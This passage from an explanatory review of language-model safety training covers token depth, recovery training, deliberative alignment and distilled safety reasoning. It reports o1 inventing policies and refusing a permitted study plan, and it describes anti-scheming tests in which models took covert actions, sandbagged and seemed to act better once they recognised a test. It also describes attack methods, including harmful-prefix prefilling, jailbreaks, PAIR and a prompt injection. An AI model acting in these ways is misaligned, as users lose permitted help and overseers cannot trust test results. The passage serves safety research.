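A developer could go from 10,000 refusals to 100,000 and add requests about email accounts and doorbell cameras, but every example would still open with a refusal. None would show a reply that begins "Sure, first download" and then refuses, so the model would not be trained directly to recover from a bad start, though it might learn to do so anyway.

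Reinforcement learning also provides few examples of recovering from a harmful start. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces such a start, so its updates tend to fall on early tokens. Human writers don't supply these examples either, because nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer and then refuses.

Meta's scaling experiment has the same limitation. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions of the model with different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. As the amount grew, safety scores rose and the worst replies gradually disappeared. The model also refused more harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The results are good evidence that more safety data improves coverage. But the reward model scored complete replies to prompts from Meta's test sets,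 so more reliable openings could have produced these scores without greater token depth.

### Recovery examples

To fix this, Qi and colleagues wrote the missing examples. A recovery example has a harmful prompt, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. For the wifi request, it might read "First, download I cannot fulfill your request." Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. Training applied the loss only to the refusal, so the model did not learn to write the harmful part.

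The researchers used only 256 harmful prompts, with answers from models. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy with its safeguards removed wrote the harmful answers. For every safety example, training also included four ordinary instructions with the original model's replies, to preserve its helpfulness. This table gives attack success rates when the reply starts with part of a harmful answer:

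| Harmful tokens supplied | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

KL divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens. Recovery training helped less completely against attacks that don't supply any of the reply. One type, which adds optimised text to the prompt, still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model's helpfulness score, a win rate against an older model, fell slightly from 51.8% to 49.5%.

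A few hundred examples in a new form greatly increased token depth, which Meta's much larger safety dataset had not done. However, the researchers started from the finished Llama-2-Chat, so recovery examples may work only in addition to ordinary refusals. The tests also used no openings longer than those in training. In a sense, the examples extended coverage to replies that have already gone wrong.

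The first words of a reply also help to explain why safety training can weaken during later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat on harmless conversation summaries raised its harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. In one run, the rate had already reached 22.1% after ten training steps. Qi and colleagues suggest that the chat model would normally begin with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the examples begin directly with the summary. Training on them therefore makes large changes to the model's predictions for the first tokens, which could also disrupt the openings of its refusals.

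The recovery-trained model reached only 2.1% after the same fine-tuning. But the original model reached just 3.8% when the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, so the fine-tuning settings caused much of the damage. When they fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples instead, raising the learning rate gradually made almost no difference to the original model, and the recovery-trained model still reached 55.2%.

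### Synthetic refusals or uniform refusals?

These results are not evidence against synthetic data in particular. Llama-2-Chat was trained on a mixture of human and synthetic data, Google has not disclosed the mixture for Gemma, and the recovery examples that helped were synthetic. A better test is to have a model write all the refusals and vary their form.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, came close to this by using one large model to edit 256 safety examples into several versions. Some versions kept both the stock refusal sentence and the explanation after it, while others kept only the explanation. They fine-tuned several base models on each version, along with ordinary instructions. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 39% of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones after training on both parts, refusing, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. It answered 71%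 after training on explanations alone, and 80% after training on explanations that named the specific request.

Safety changed little. On one test, the version trained on explanations alone and the version trained on both parts each complied with 2% of harmful requests. On a second test, though, the explanations-only version complied with 6% and the other with 2%. Moving the stock sentence to the end of the reply also reduced needless refusals. So the sentence's wording and position had their own effect, even though the same model had edited every version.

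*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on persistence. It found that a model learns a fixed refusal much as it learns an arbitrary fixed sentence. The model reproduced either one almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, including on new harmful prompts. Both produced large gradients (58.6 for the refusal and 54.4 for the arbitrary sentence), compared with 7.3 for replies written for the particular prompt. The fixed refusals were a poor match for what the model would normally write, so training had to force the model to produce them.

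The researchers then compared fixed refusals with replies from a model instructed to analyse how and why each request was harmful. They measured the harmful-response rate after safety training and again after further fine-tuning, counting any reply that scored at least 3 out of 5 for harm:

| Model and safety replies | After safety training | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
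| Qwen2.5-7B, varied replies | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B, fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B, varied replies | 10.5% | 70.1% |

The varied replies were model-written and did better both times, so uniformity seems to be a bigger problem than synthetic origin. But even with varied replies, most of the safety gain disappeared. The varied replies were also longer and more specific than the fixed ones, and the gradient measurements can't separate the effects of variety, length and specificity. None of these studies compared human-written and model-written refusals that were equally varied. I expect synthetic generation to make uniformity more likely, because one model following one instruction can easily repeat the same opening thousands of times, though a developer can instruct it not to.

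### Measurements of depth since 2024

Changing how training uses the same data can also increase token depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used DPO, whose training pairs include harmful replies and so provide some training signal on their later tokens. But DPO compares whole replies. It trains the model to widen the gap in log probability between the safe and harmful reply, relative to a reference model, and the signal weakens as the gap grows. If the first few tokens create a wide gap, little signal is left to change the rest.

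The curriculum method sorts the pairs from easy to hard, trains in three stages, and makes the latest model the new reference after each stage. This resets the gap to zero, which may be why the method's effect extends further into the reply. The method suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, measured on a logarithmic scale. Total suppression over the measured reply grew about threefold, so the method strengthened the effect throughout instead of shifting it towards later tokens.

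When replies started with harmful text, the full method cut the attack success rate from 60.0% under standard DPO to 23.5% for Qwen3-8B, and from 41.6% to 29.1% for Llama 3 8B. Sorting the preference pairs without the other changes left Qwen3-8B at 59.3%, so sorting alone did not produce the gain. On ordinary harmful prompts, the full method needed 75% of the pairs to match standard DPO trained on all of them. All the tests used models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and in most of them the researchers had first removed the models' existing safeguards.

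Recovery training became less effective as the harmful opening grew longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, supplied up to thousands of tokens of a harmful answer and checked whether the model refused within the next 50. After 500 tokens, an ordinary Gemma 2 9B almost never refused, while a recovery-trained version refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set. Recovery training therefore had some effect well beyond the 100 tokens in Qi and colleagues' recipe. However, 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

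The alternative, Any-Depth Alignment, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. At regular intervals, a program makes a temporary copy of the unfinished reply and inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model continues this copy for up to 20 tokens, and if these contain a refusal, the program stops the real reply. The method relies on shallow training, which taught the model to refuse immediately after that marker. With this method, Gemma 2 9B refused in 79% to 94% of cases after 500 harmful tokens.

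A second version uses a small classifier to read the model's internal activity at the marker. It caught nearly all harmful replies at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, it still caught more than 99% at a depth of 100 tokens. This suggests a model can represent a reply as harmful while continuing to write it. But some harmful text can appear before the program intervenes, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the program off.

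Distance from the start of the reply is also an incomplete measure of depth. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage could redirect a reply even after a long refusal. Their models became more robust when trained to recover from such passages at many positions in the reply.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to write an assessment and commit to a decision before it replies. The KL divergence between the models with and without this training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision, and faded in the reply. The researchers could make the reply safer or less safe by overwriting the decision. The reply still depended heavily on a few tokens, but these now followed a written assessment instead of forming a stock opening.

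## Deliberative alignment: training on reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI's deliberative alignment also trains a model to write an assessment before it replies, and the assessment refers to a written safety policy. OpenAI used the method for its o-series models, which produce a long chain of thought before each answer. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, blame many failures of earlier safety training on two limitations. Models had to reply at once, even to difficult requests, and their training data never included the safety rules, so they had to infer them from large sets of labelled examples.

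### From policy to training example

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, using no safety data. Each safety prompt has a category label, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has its own policy text. For the neighbour's wifi request, OpenAI would put the policy on illicit wrongdoing in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. The model then writes its reasoning and an answer. It might reason that the network belongs to someone else and that the policy prohibits instructions for breaking the law, so it should decline.

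A separate grader model with access to the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then deletes the policy from the remaining examples, leaving the request, the reasoning and the answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains the helpful model to produce the reasoning and answer from the request alone. Since the reasoning refers to a policy that is no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn what the policy contains to predict this text well.

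In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model responds to more prompts, and the same grader scores the responses against the policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* points out that OpenAI selects for good reasoning in fine-tuning but avoids doing so in reinforcement learning. If the grader rewarded the reasoning as well, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, even if it had little to do with how the model reaches its answers.

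People write the policies and evaluate the finished model, but they write none of the reasoning or answers. Guan and colleagues expect this to matter more as models improve, because fewer people will be qualified to label the models' output. OpenAI's announcement, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), omits the number of training examples, so outsiders can't relate the results to the amount of data.

### What o1 does with an encoded request

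The announcement includes part of a chain of thought from o1, the first full model in the series. A user had written a request in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and told the model to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. A model that had only learned what harmful requests usually look like might fail to detect one in the scrambled letters.

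In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message and finds that the user wants to hide a business's payments from the police. It considers that the business may be legal, then recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law. It concludes that the encoding and the formatting instructions are meant to get around the policy. Its whole answer is "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that."

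This refusal is as much a stock phrase as Llama-2-Chat's refusals, but it follows a long passage about the particular request. Training on such examples teaches the model to predict that whole passage as well as the refusal. Much of the passage varies by request, so the model has far more to learn than a standard opening. That is a reason to expect greater token depth, but OpenAI's benchmarks do not test for it because they score finished answers.

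Recalling a policy from memory can also go wrong. For the o1 system card, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2024) used GPT-4o to look for deception in about 102,000 responses to synthetic ChatGPT prompts. It flagged 180, and in 91 of those o1 had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one example, a user asked for a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. o1 decided that writing one would be academic cheating, which it called "doping", and refused.

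The rate is low, at 0.09%, though the monitor was looking for deception and could have missed other invented rules. OpenAI does not trace these errors to deliberative alignment, but they are the kind you would expect from a model that has learned to cite rules from memory.

### How different is it from Constitutional AI?

OpenAI contrasts deliberative alignment with Constitutional AI, which left the principles and critiques out of the training data. OpenAI's method trains the model to write the equivalent of those critiques, including their references to the policy. The 2022 Constitutional AI assistant also replied immediately, whereas o1 reasons about the policy before each reply.

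Astral Codex Ten describes deliberative alignment as "constitutional AI + chain of thought", a straightforward extension of existing technology. In both methods, people write principles, a model produces examples that follow them, and a model judges the results. BlueDot Impact's *Deliberative alignment* describes a reinforcement learning stage that amounts to RLAIF. Deliberative alignment also deletes the policy before training, as Meta had already done with its safety instructions when it made synthetic refusals for Llama 2.

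Although the procedure is much the same, as the sceptics say, the change in what the model learns to write could still affect generalisation. A model that has only seen good replies to requests about wifi and email accounts has to work out what they have in common. If it has also learned to write that the policy forbids helping people get into other people's property, it can apply that rule to a doorbell camera, provided its reasoning guides its answer. To test this, a developer could train two copies of a reasoning model on the same prompts and answers, but include references to the policy in only one copy's training data.

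The contrast also applies mainly to Constitutional AI as it was in 2022. Claude models now train on the content of the constitution too.

### o1 on harmful and harmless requests

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, which had conventional safety training and does not reason before it answers. The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) adds GPT-4.5 to the comparison. It was the company's largest model at the time, but its training methods were similar to GPT-4o's. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

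| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, strongest jailbreaks | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Jailbreaks from human testers | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Difficult harmful requests | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

StrongREJECT combines harmful questions with known jailbreak techniques. The score here, goodness@0.1, measures how safe the model is against the 10% of techniques that work best for each question. A model that is safe against most jailbreaks but always fails against a few can therefore score badly. XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

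The gain on StrongREJECT is very large, and a bigger model that lacked both reasoning and the new safety training did not match it. o1 also answered slightly more of the harmless questions, so it did not become safer by refusing everything. But all three models scored close to the maximum on jailbreaks from human testers, so o1 could not show a clear advantage there.

Smaller differences in these cards deserve caution. GPT-4o scored 0.924 on XSTest in the o1 card and 0.89 in the GPT-4.5 card, a bigger change than the gap between GPT-4o and o1 in either card. On the difficult harmful requests, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.713 to 0.83 while o1's stayed at 0.92, which cut o1's lead by more than half. OpenAI's updates to its models could have caused these shifts, as could changes to the tests or their grading.

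These tests mostly measure coverage, because they use recognisable harmful questions and published jailbreaks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment* (2025), adds that the jailbreaks were designed to work against models without the new training. An attacker who knows that a model will reason about a policy can target that reasoning instead. A test set that OpenAI later built from attacks on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, gives some idea of how much this matters. On this set, o3-mini replied safely to only 26% of the prompts, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 63% for o1. As OpenAI notes, attacks chosen for their success against one model will make that model look worse than the others. But o1 still replied unsafely to more than a third of the prompts, even though they were not written to defeat it.

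Guan and colleagues also ran ablations, leaving out parts of the method to see what each contributed. They concluded that fine-tuning on the policy reasoning gives the model a strong starting tendency, and that reinforcement learning then refines how it reasons about safety. Much of the improvement therefore came from the synthetic examples, before any reward was involved. But the ablations compared training stages, so they don't show how the results would change with ten times as many examples.

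### Languages and encodings missing from the safety data

A more demanding test is whether a model behaves safely when requests take forms missing from its safety data. Guan and colleagues tested this with other languages and encoded text, and report strong generalisation. If a model trained on safety examples only in plain English also declines the wifi request in Korean or in ROT13, its developer did not need to add examples for each language and code.

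Whether this is far generalisation depends on what has to transfer. The model learned to read Korean and decode ROT13 elsewhere in its training. Once it has translated the request in its chain of thought, it can apply the usual policy to a familiar English request about wifi. Reasoning can therefore turn an unfamiliar request into one that the safety data already covers. This is valuable, but it is weaker generalisation than behaving well in an unfamiliar kind of situation, such as finding a colleague's password while looking for an invoice.

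The transfer to encodings was also incomplete. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), an outside study of o1, found that the model was safer overall but still vulnerable, especially when attackers expressed requests in mathematical form. The policy reasoning might have helped less with these requests because a request recast as a mathematics problem may never turn back into a recognizably harmful sentence, whereas decoding ROT13 recovers the original sentence exactly.

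### Safety data and time to think

o1 differs from GPT-4o both in its safety data and in how long it reasons, so the benchmark scores alone cannot separate the two. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, kept the training fixed and varied only the amount of reasoning in two early o1 models. They did no extra training against the attacks and did not tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

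Many of the tasks had nothing to do with harmful content. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers, where an attacker had inserted text meant to make it answer 42 regardless of the problem. Longer reasoning generally made such attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. In a few cases it rose first, possibly because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. Since the prompt fully specified the correct behaviour, this gain came from reasoning at answer time, not from more safety data.

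Harmful requests were harder to defend against. An attacking program that kept rewording a request often found a version that the model could answer without clearly breaking the policy. Longer reasoning did not reliably stop this, because reasoning cannot settle a question that the policy leaves open. For example, someone who asks how to plagiarise an essay might get general information about plagiarism, and human graders often disagreed about whether such replies were harmful.

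Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to respond safely under attack: it must distinguish instructions from other text, a safety policy must exist, the model must know the policy, and it must be able to apply the policy to unfamiliar cases. Their results concern the last requirement. For harmful requests, the models relied on what they had learned about OpenAI's policies in safety training. This suggests that the training data supplies the rule and the reasoning applies it, and that neither would be enough alone.

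*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) supports this view. It proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the components of an attack are closer to the model's training data, and predicts that already robust models gain the most. If so, longer reasoning makes good coverage more valuable but can't replace it.

The benefit also depends on whether attackers can read the reasoning. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust assuming attackers could not see it, but less robust when they could. For example, a model might work out how to get into a wifi network while deciding whether to help, so its reasoning would reveal the method even if its answer declined to. ChatGPT shows users only a summary of o1's reasoning, but anyone running an open model can read all of it. Attackers can also try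 to shorten the reasoning, as in the "think less" attack that Zaremba and colleagues introduced.

### Training against covert behaviour

Following a content policy is a narrow goal. Mowshowitz thinks deliberative alignment is an excellent way to stop an already well-aligned model from making mistakes within a fixed set of rules, but he would be frightened to see it used as the main alignment strategy. If the model's underlying aims were wrong, careful reasoning might only help it pursue them. The model's own judgements also feed back into its training, so an early error could grow.

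In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried deliberative alignment on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues), measures covert actions, a broader category that includes secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test. A model might do badly on purpose if it had read that a high score would prevent its release. Nobody asks the model to misbehave, so it can't rely on recognising a harmful request.

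The researchers wrote a short set of principles against covert action and strategic deception. The principles also required the model to be open about its reasoning and to bring conflicts to people instead of settling them alone. The researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about these principles, and tested them in more than 180 environments that differed from the training data, grouped into 26 evaluations.

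| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Both rates fell about thirtyfold. This is better evidence of far generalisation than o1's refusal scores, because the environments were new and the models had to recognise unprompted that a principle applied. Some covert actions remained. In another test, the researchers trained a hidden goal into a model before giving it the anti-scheming training. The model largely stopped pursuing the goal, but further adversarial testing uncovered misbehaviour.

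The main complication is that the models often recognised that they were being tested, and their chains of thought mentioned this more often after the anti-scheming training. When the researchers altered what the chains of thought said about being tested, models took covert actions less often if they were aware of a test and more often if they were unaware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that the training worked partly by making models better at spotting tests. Such a model could behave worse in ordinary use than it does in tests.

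A rough calculation gives a sense of how much awareness could explain. Suppose training had no effect except to make o3 recognise more tests, and o3 still acted covertly in at least 13% of the cases it did not recognise. For the overall rate to fall to 0.4%, unrecognised tests could make up at most

0.4 / 13 ≈ 3%

of the total, so o3 would have to recognise about 97% of the tests. That seems a lot to attribute to awareness alone, but a model can recognise a test without writing so in its chain of thought. Awareness could also explain a large part of the improvement without explaining all of it.

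Li and colleagues found that midtraining on synthetic documents beat a deliberative alignment baseline. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that models in open reproductions of the method kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training.

### Later OpenAI models

Later o-series models had results similar to o1's. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, o3-mini gave safe replies to 90% of the difficult harmful requests, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, and both models scored 0.88 on XSTest. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports safe replies to 97% and 96% of StrongREJECT prompts, about level with o1. Those percentages come from a more lenient measure than o1's 0.87 on goodness@0.1, which counts only the strongest jailbreaks, so they do not mean that o3 improved on o1.

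By August 2025, OpenAI had identified a weakness in training these models to reason about whether the user seemed malicious. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two versions of a question about igniting fireworks material from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but a change of tone was enough to change the answer. o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering problem, then refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, citing the policy on weapons.

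For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the two stages of deliberative alignment but changed the behaviour they taught. In fine-tuning, the reasoning now chooses between a full answer, a safe answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each response is

r = h · s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a general account of common methods might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to be as useful as the policy allows, even when it can't tell what the user intends.

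Yuan and colleagues compared the old and new training on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. They tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. The new training made replies safer when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, and left them about as safe when it was clearly malicious. On malicious requests, safe replies also scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because the model offered alternatives instead of a flat refusal. Since both versions had the same amount of safety training, the gain came from changing what the examples and rewards taught.

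## Copying safety reasoning from large models into small ones

OpenAI described how deliberative alignment works but kept its training data private, so outside researchers built their own. OpenAI's model trained on reasoning it had written itself. In most open versions, a large reasoning model (the teacher) writes the reasoning, and a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate it through supervised fine-tuning. Students learn to write about safety before they answer, but they are less consistent in acting on what they wrote.

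### SafeChain and STAR-1

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) built one of the first such datasets from 50,000 prompts in WildJailbreak, an existing collection. Half were harmful requests, some of them written as jailbreaks, and half were harmless prompts in the same styles. The teacher, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, answered each prompt five times. Llama Guard, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe, checked the answers. The researchers kept a prompt only if all five answers were labelled safe, then picked one of the five at random. This produced 40,000 examples, 55% of them answers to harmless prompts.

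The filter discards every prompt to which the teacher gave even one harmful response, so the dataset lacks the requests that were hardest for the teacher. Such responses were common, with a rate of 45% on StrongREJECT's harmful questions. The teacher also was not given a written policy, so its reasoning does not cite rules as o1's does.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) followed OpenAI's method more closely. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources, then removed near-duplicates and any that closely resembled the test questions. Only 40,961 remained, which suggests how much repetition a large safety dataset can contain. The researchers wrote policies for eight categories of harm, based on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model than SafeChain's teacher, answered each request with the relevant policy in its prompt.

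GPT-4o then scored each example out of 10 on three criteria: whether it was safe, whether it used only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was sound and matched the answer. Just 2,368 examples, under 6%, got full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing an example whose source and category were both over-represented.

### More examples or better ones

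Wang and colleagues trained two DeepSeek models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on different selections of data and averaged their harmful-response rates over four tests. Going from 1,000 randomly chosen SafeChain examples to all 40,000 lowered the rate from 33.9% to 28.7% for the smaller model and from 32.9% to 29.4% for the larger one. Choosing better examples helped more. Training on 1,000 STAR examples with an average score of 7.7 gave rates of 24.0% for the smaller model and 16.1% for the larger one, compared with 9.7% and 6.7% after training on the 1,000 with full marks.

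So on these tests, quality mattered more than a fortyfold increase in volume. But no model in the comparison was trained on all 41,000 STAR examples, so it's unclear whether more good examples would have helped further. The tests also measured only how models respond to harmful requests immediately after training, so they wouldn't detect the benefit found in the *LoX* experiment, where a larger dataset made safety more persistent under later fine-tuning.

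A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully generated safety examples. Its average attack success rate was 6.7%, compared with 3.3% for RealSafe-R1, a model of the same size trained on 15,000. At 32 billion parameters, the model trained on the smaller dataset had the lower rate, 3.3% compared with 5.3% for RealSafe-R1. The 7-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 refused 36% of harmless questions from XSTest, while the other 7-billion-parameter model refused 6.7%. However, the smaller dataset also included 100 XSTest questions, so that model had been trained on the same kind of question.

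STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, and models trained on it became too cautious. Two of them answered about 69% of XSTest's harmless questions, with partial refusals counted as half. Adding harmless examples raised this figure to 78%, but it also raised the harmful-response rate from 6.0% to 9.7%. SafeChain has plenty of harmless examples, but *ThinkSafe* (2026) measured harmful-response rates of 36% to 73% in small Qwen3 models trained on it.

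### Safer teachers did not reliably produce safer students

Pathmanathan and Huang used the 41,000 STAR prompts to test many more combinations of teacher and student. The seven teachers were reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and the six students were ordinary chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Each teacher wrote reasoning and answers with the relevant policy in its prompt, Llama Guard removed the unsafe responses, and each student trained on the rest. The students were then tested on WildJailbreak, StrongREJECT and DAN, which in this study is a set of 1,405 jailbreak prompts.

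Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but this safety did not always carry over. The table gives attack success rates on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts for three of the students and five of the teachers:

| Teacher | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 48.1% | 18.7% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 14.4% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
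| DeepSeek 8B | 11.6% | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 15.4% | 25.6% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek 70B | 13.7% | 47.3% | 19.3% |
| QwQ 32B | 37.6% | 20.4% | 54.2% |

Each of the three students was safest after learning from the 8-billion-parameter teacher. The largest teacher made the Llama student more than twice as unsafe as before training. A shared model family doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek had built both teachers from Llama models. However, the 14-billion-parameter student solved only 44% of school maths problems after learning from the smallest teacher, compared with 87% after learning from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher.

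For 12 of the 42 pairs, the paper also reports results after reinforcement learning, which did not reliably help either. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, reinforcement learning cut Qwen 2.5 1.5B's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 26.5% to 10.2% but raised the Llama student's from 11.0% to 34.1%.

The rise is surprising because Llama Guard supplied the reward as well as the final judgement. It had also filtered the training data, so its mistakes could affect all three steps. If it tended to miss harmful instructions written as fiction, the filter would keep answers containing them, reinforcement learning would reward such answers, and the test would count them as safe. Jiang and colleagues had compared Llama Guard with human labels on 272 answers from reasoning models, excluding answers that people found ambiguous. It agreed with 88% of the labels, the most of the four automatic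 judges. The remaining errors could make the rates in the table too low or too high, although it is hard to attribute the largest gaps between teachers to the judge alone.

### Eight answers to the same prompt

Many of the students' failures were inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each prompt, students answered safely more than half the time on a large share of the prompts they had failed.

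In one example, a user asks how a scientist in a novel might make a fictional virus deadlier. The trained student has learned to reason about safety policies, but two of its answers reach different conclusions. One says that the request violates the policies and declines. The other calls the changes "purely fictional and harmless" and concludes that the student can describe them.

This matters when users can try again. If a student answers a request safely 70% of the time, and its answers are independent, someone who asks five times gets at least one harmful answer with probability

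1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

To find where the unsafe answers came from, the researchers compared each trained student with the chat model it had been before the safety reasoning training. They measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at every token and averaged it over the prompt and answer. The average tended to be lower for unsafe answers, meaning the student's predictions on that text were closer to the original model's.

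They also compared the models' internal activity at the last token of each answer. If the activity in one layer is a list of numbers, h for the trained student and g for the original, their cosine similarity is

(h · g) / (|h| |g|)

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Unsafe answers had higher similarity, and this measure separated them from safe answers more clearly than KL divergence did.

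Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe answers to behaviour left over from the original model. The evidence fits this, but some of the pattern would appear even if their explanation were wrong. The training taught the model to write text like refusals that cite policy, while the original model might have written harmful instructions without it. Low divergence may therefore partly reflect what an answer contains rather than what caused it.

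The researchers then used the measure to choose between answers, generating eight and keeping the one whose internal activity was least similar to the original model's. Compared with taking a single answer, this lowered attack success rates by an average of 28% on DAN, 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT. These are relative reductions, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 14%. Picking an answer at random made almost no difference. After reinforcement learning, the same selection still cut the rates by 22%, 35% and 48%, which suggests that the leftover behaviour had survived. The KL results from that stage are harder to use because the paper's summary is inconsistent with its results for individual models.

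The gains imply that safe behaviour was present but not dependable. However, even a model that answers harmfully 70% of the time would give at least one safe answer in eight with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Besides requiring extra computing, the selection reduced accuracy by about 8% on school maths and 11% on general knowledge, again in relative terms. Neither test measures over-refusal, and choosing the answer least like a chat model's usual output may favour refusals.

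### What "deep, but uncertain" means

In this work, "uncertain" refers to variation between answers, not hesitation within a single answer. Keeping the answer in which the student was most confident instead raised attack success rates by 46% to 87%, so a developer could not fix the problem by relying on the student's confidence.

The evidence for "deep" comes from an attack called PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request based on the student's replies. Safety reasoning cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 18% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 88% to 68% for Llama 3.2 1B. Choosing among eight answers left the rates almost unchanged, at 18% and 66%. Resisting a persistent attacker is valuable, but it differs from token depth, which the researchers did not test.

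Leftover behaviour counts against depth if depth means that safety training changes the whole of a reply to a harmful request, because training changed the unsafe answers relatively little. But the pattern may differ from the one in Llama-2-Chat, where training mostly changed the first few tokens. A student might instead follow its new reasoning throughout most answers and its old behaviour throughout the others. The averages can't distinguish these patterns because they don't show where in an answer the two models differ.

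Any model that samples its words will vary its answers to some extent. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, SafeChain's teacher answered a set of 60 harmful questions safely 60% of the time, but gave five safe answers out of five to only a third of the questions. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that their student models have a more specific problem than this variation. When they applied the same selection to ordinary chat models, using the pretrained versions as the originals, attack success rates changed by less than 3%. They suggest that leftover behaviour may be a by-product of adding reasoning to a model that did not have it.

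### Short reasoning, long reasoning and none

Zhang and colleagues tested on four reasoning models whether shortening the deliberation makes students less safe, as it should if long deliberation made them safe. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, had larger models answer in several styles, and trained the four models on 1,000 safe answers in each style plus 100 harmless examples.

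Copying DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning worked poorly, even after a filter removed unsafe answers. Much of the remaining reasoning rejected the harmful request but considered going along with its framing, for example by refusing in the voice of a character the user specified. The filter let such examples through because they contain nothing harmful in themselves, so their share rose from 33% to 66%. In a test with 250 examples per version, removing them along with the other risky patterns cut attack success from 45% to 21%. The researchers then told DeepSeek-R1 to refuse immediately and not look for alternatives, which produced the improved long reasoning in the table below.

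The short reasoning was less than half as long. The template was a checklist of eight kinds of harm, each marked yes or no. Examples without reasoning had an empty reasoning section and one fixed refusal sentence. These are average attack success rates over three kinds of attack:

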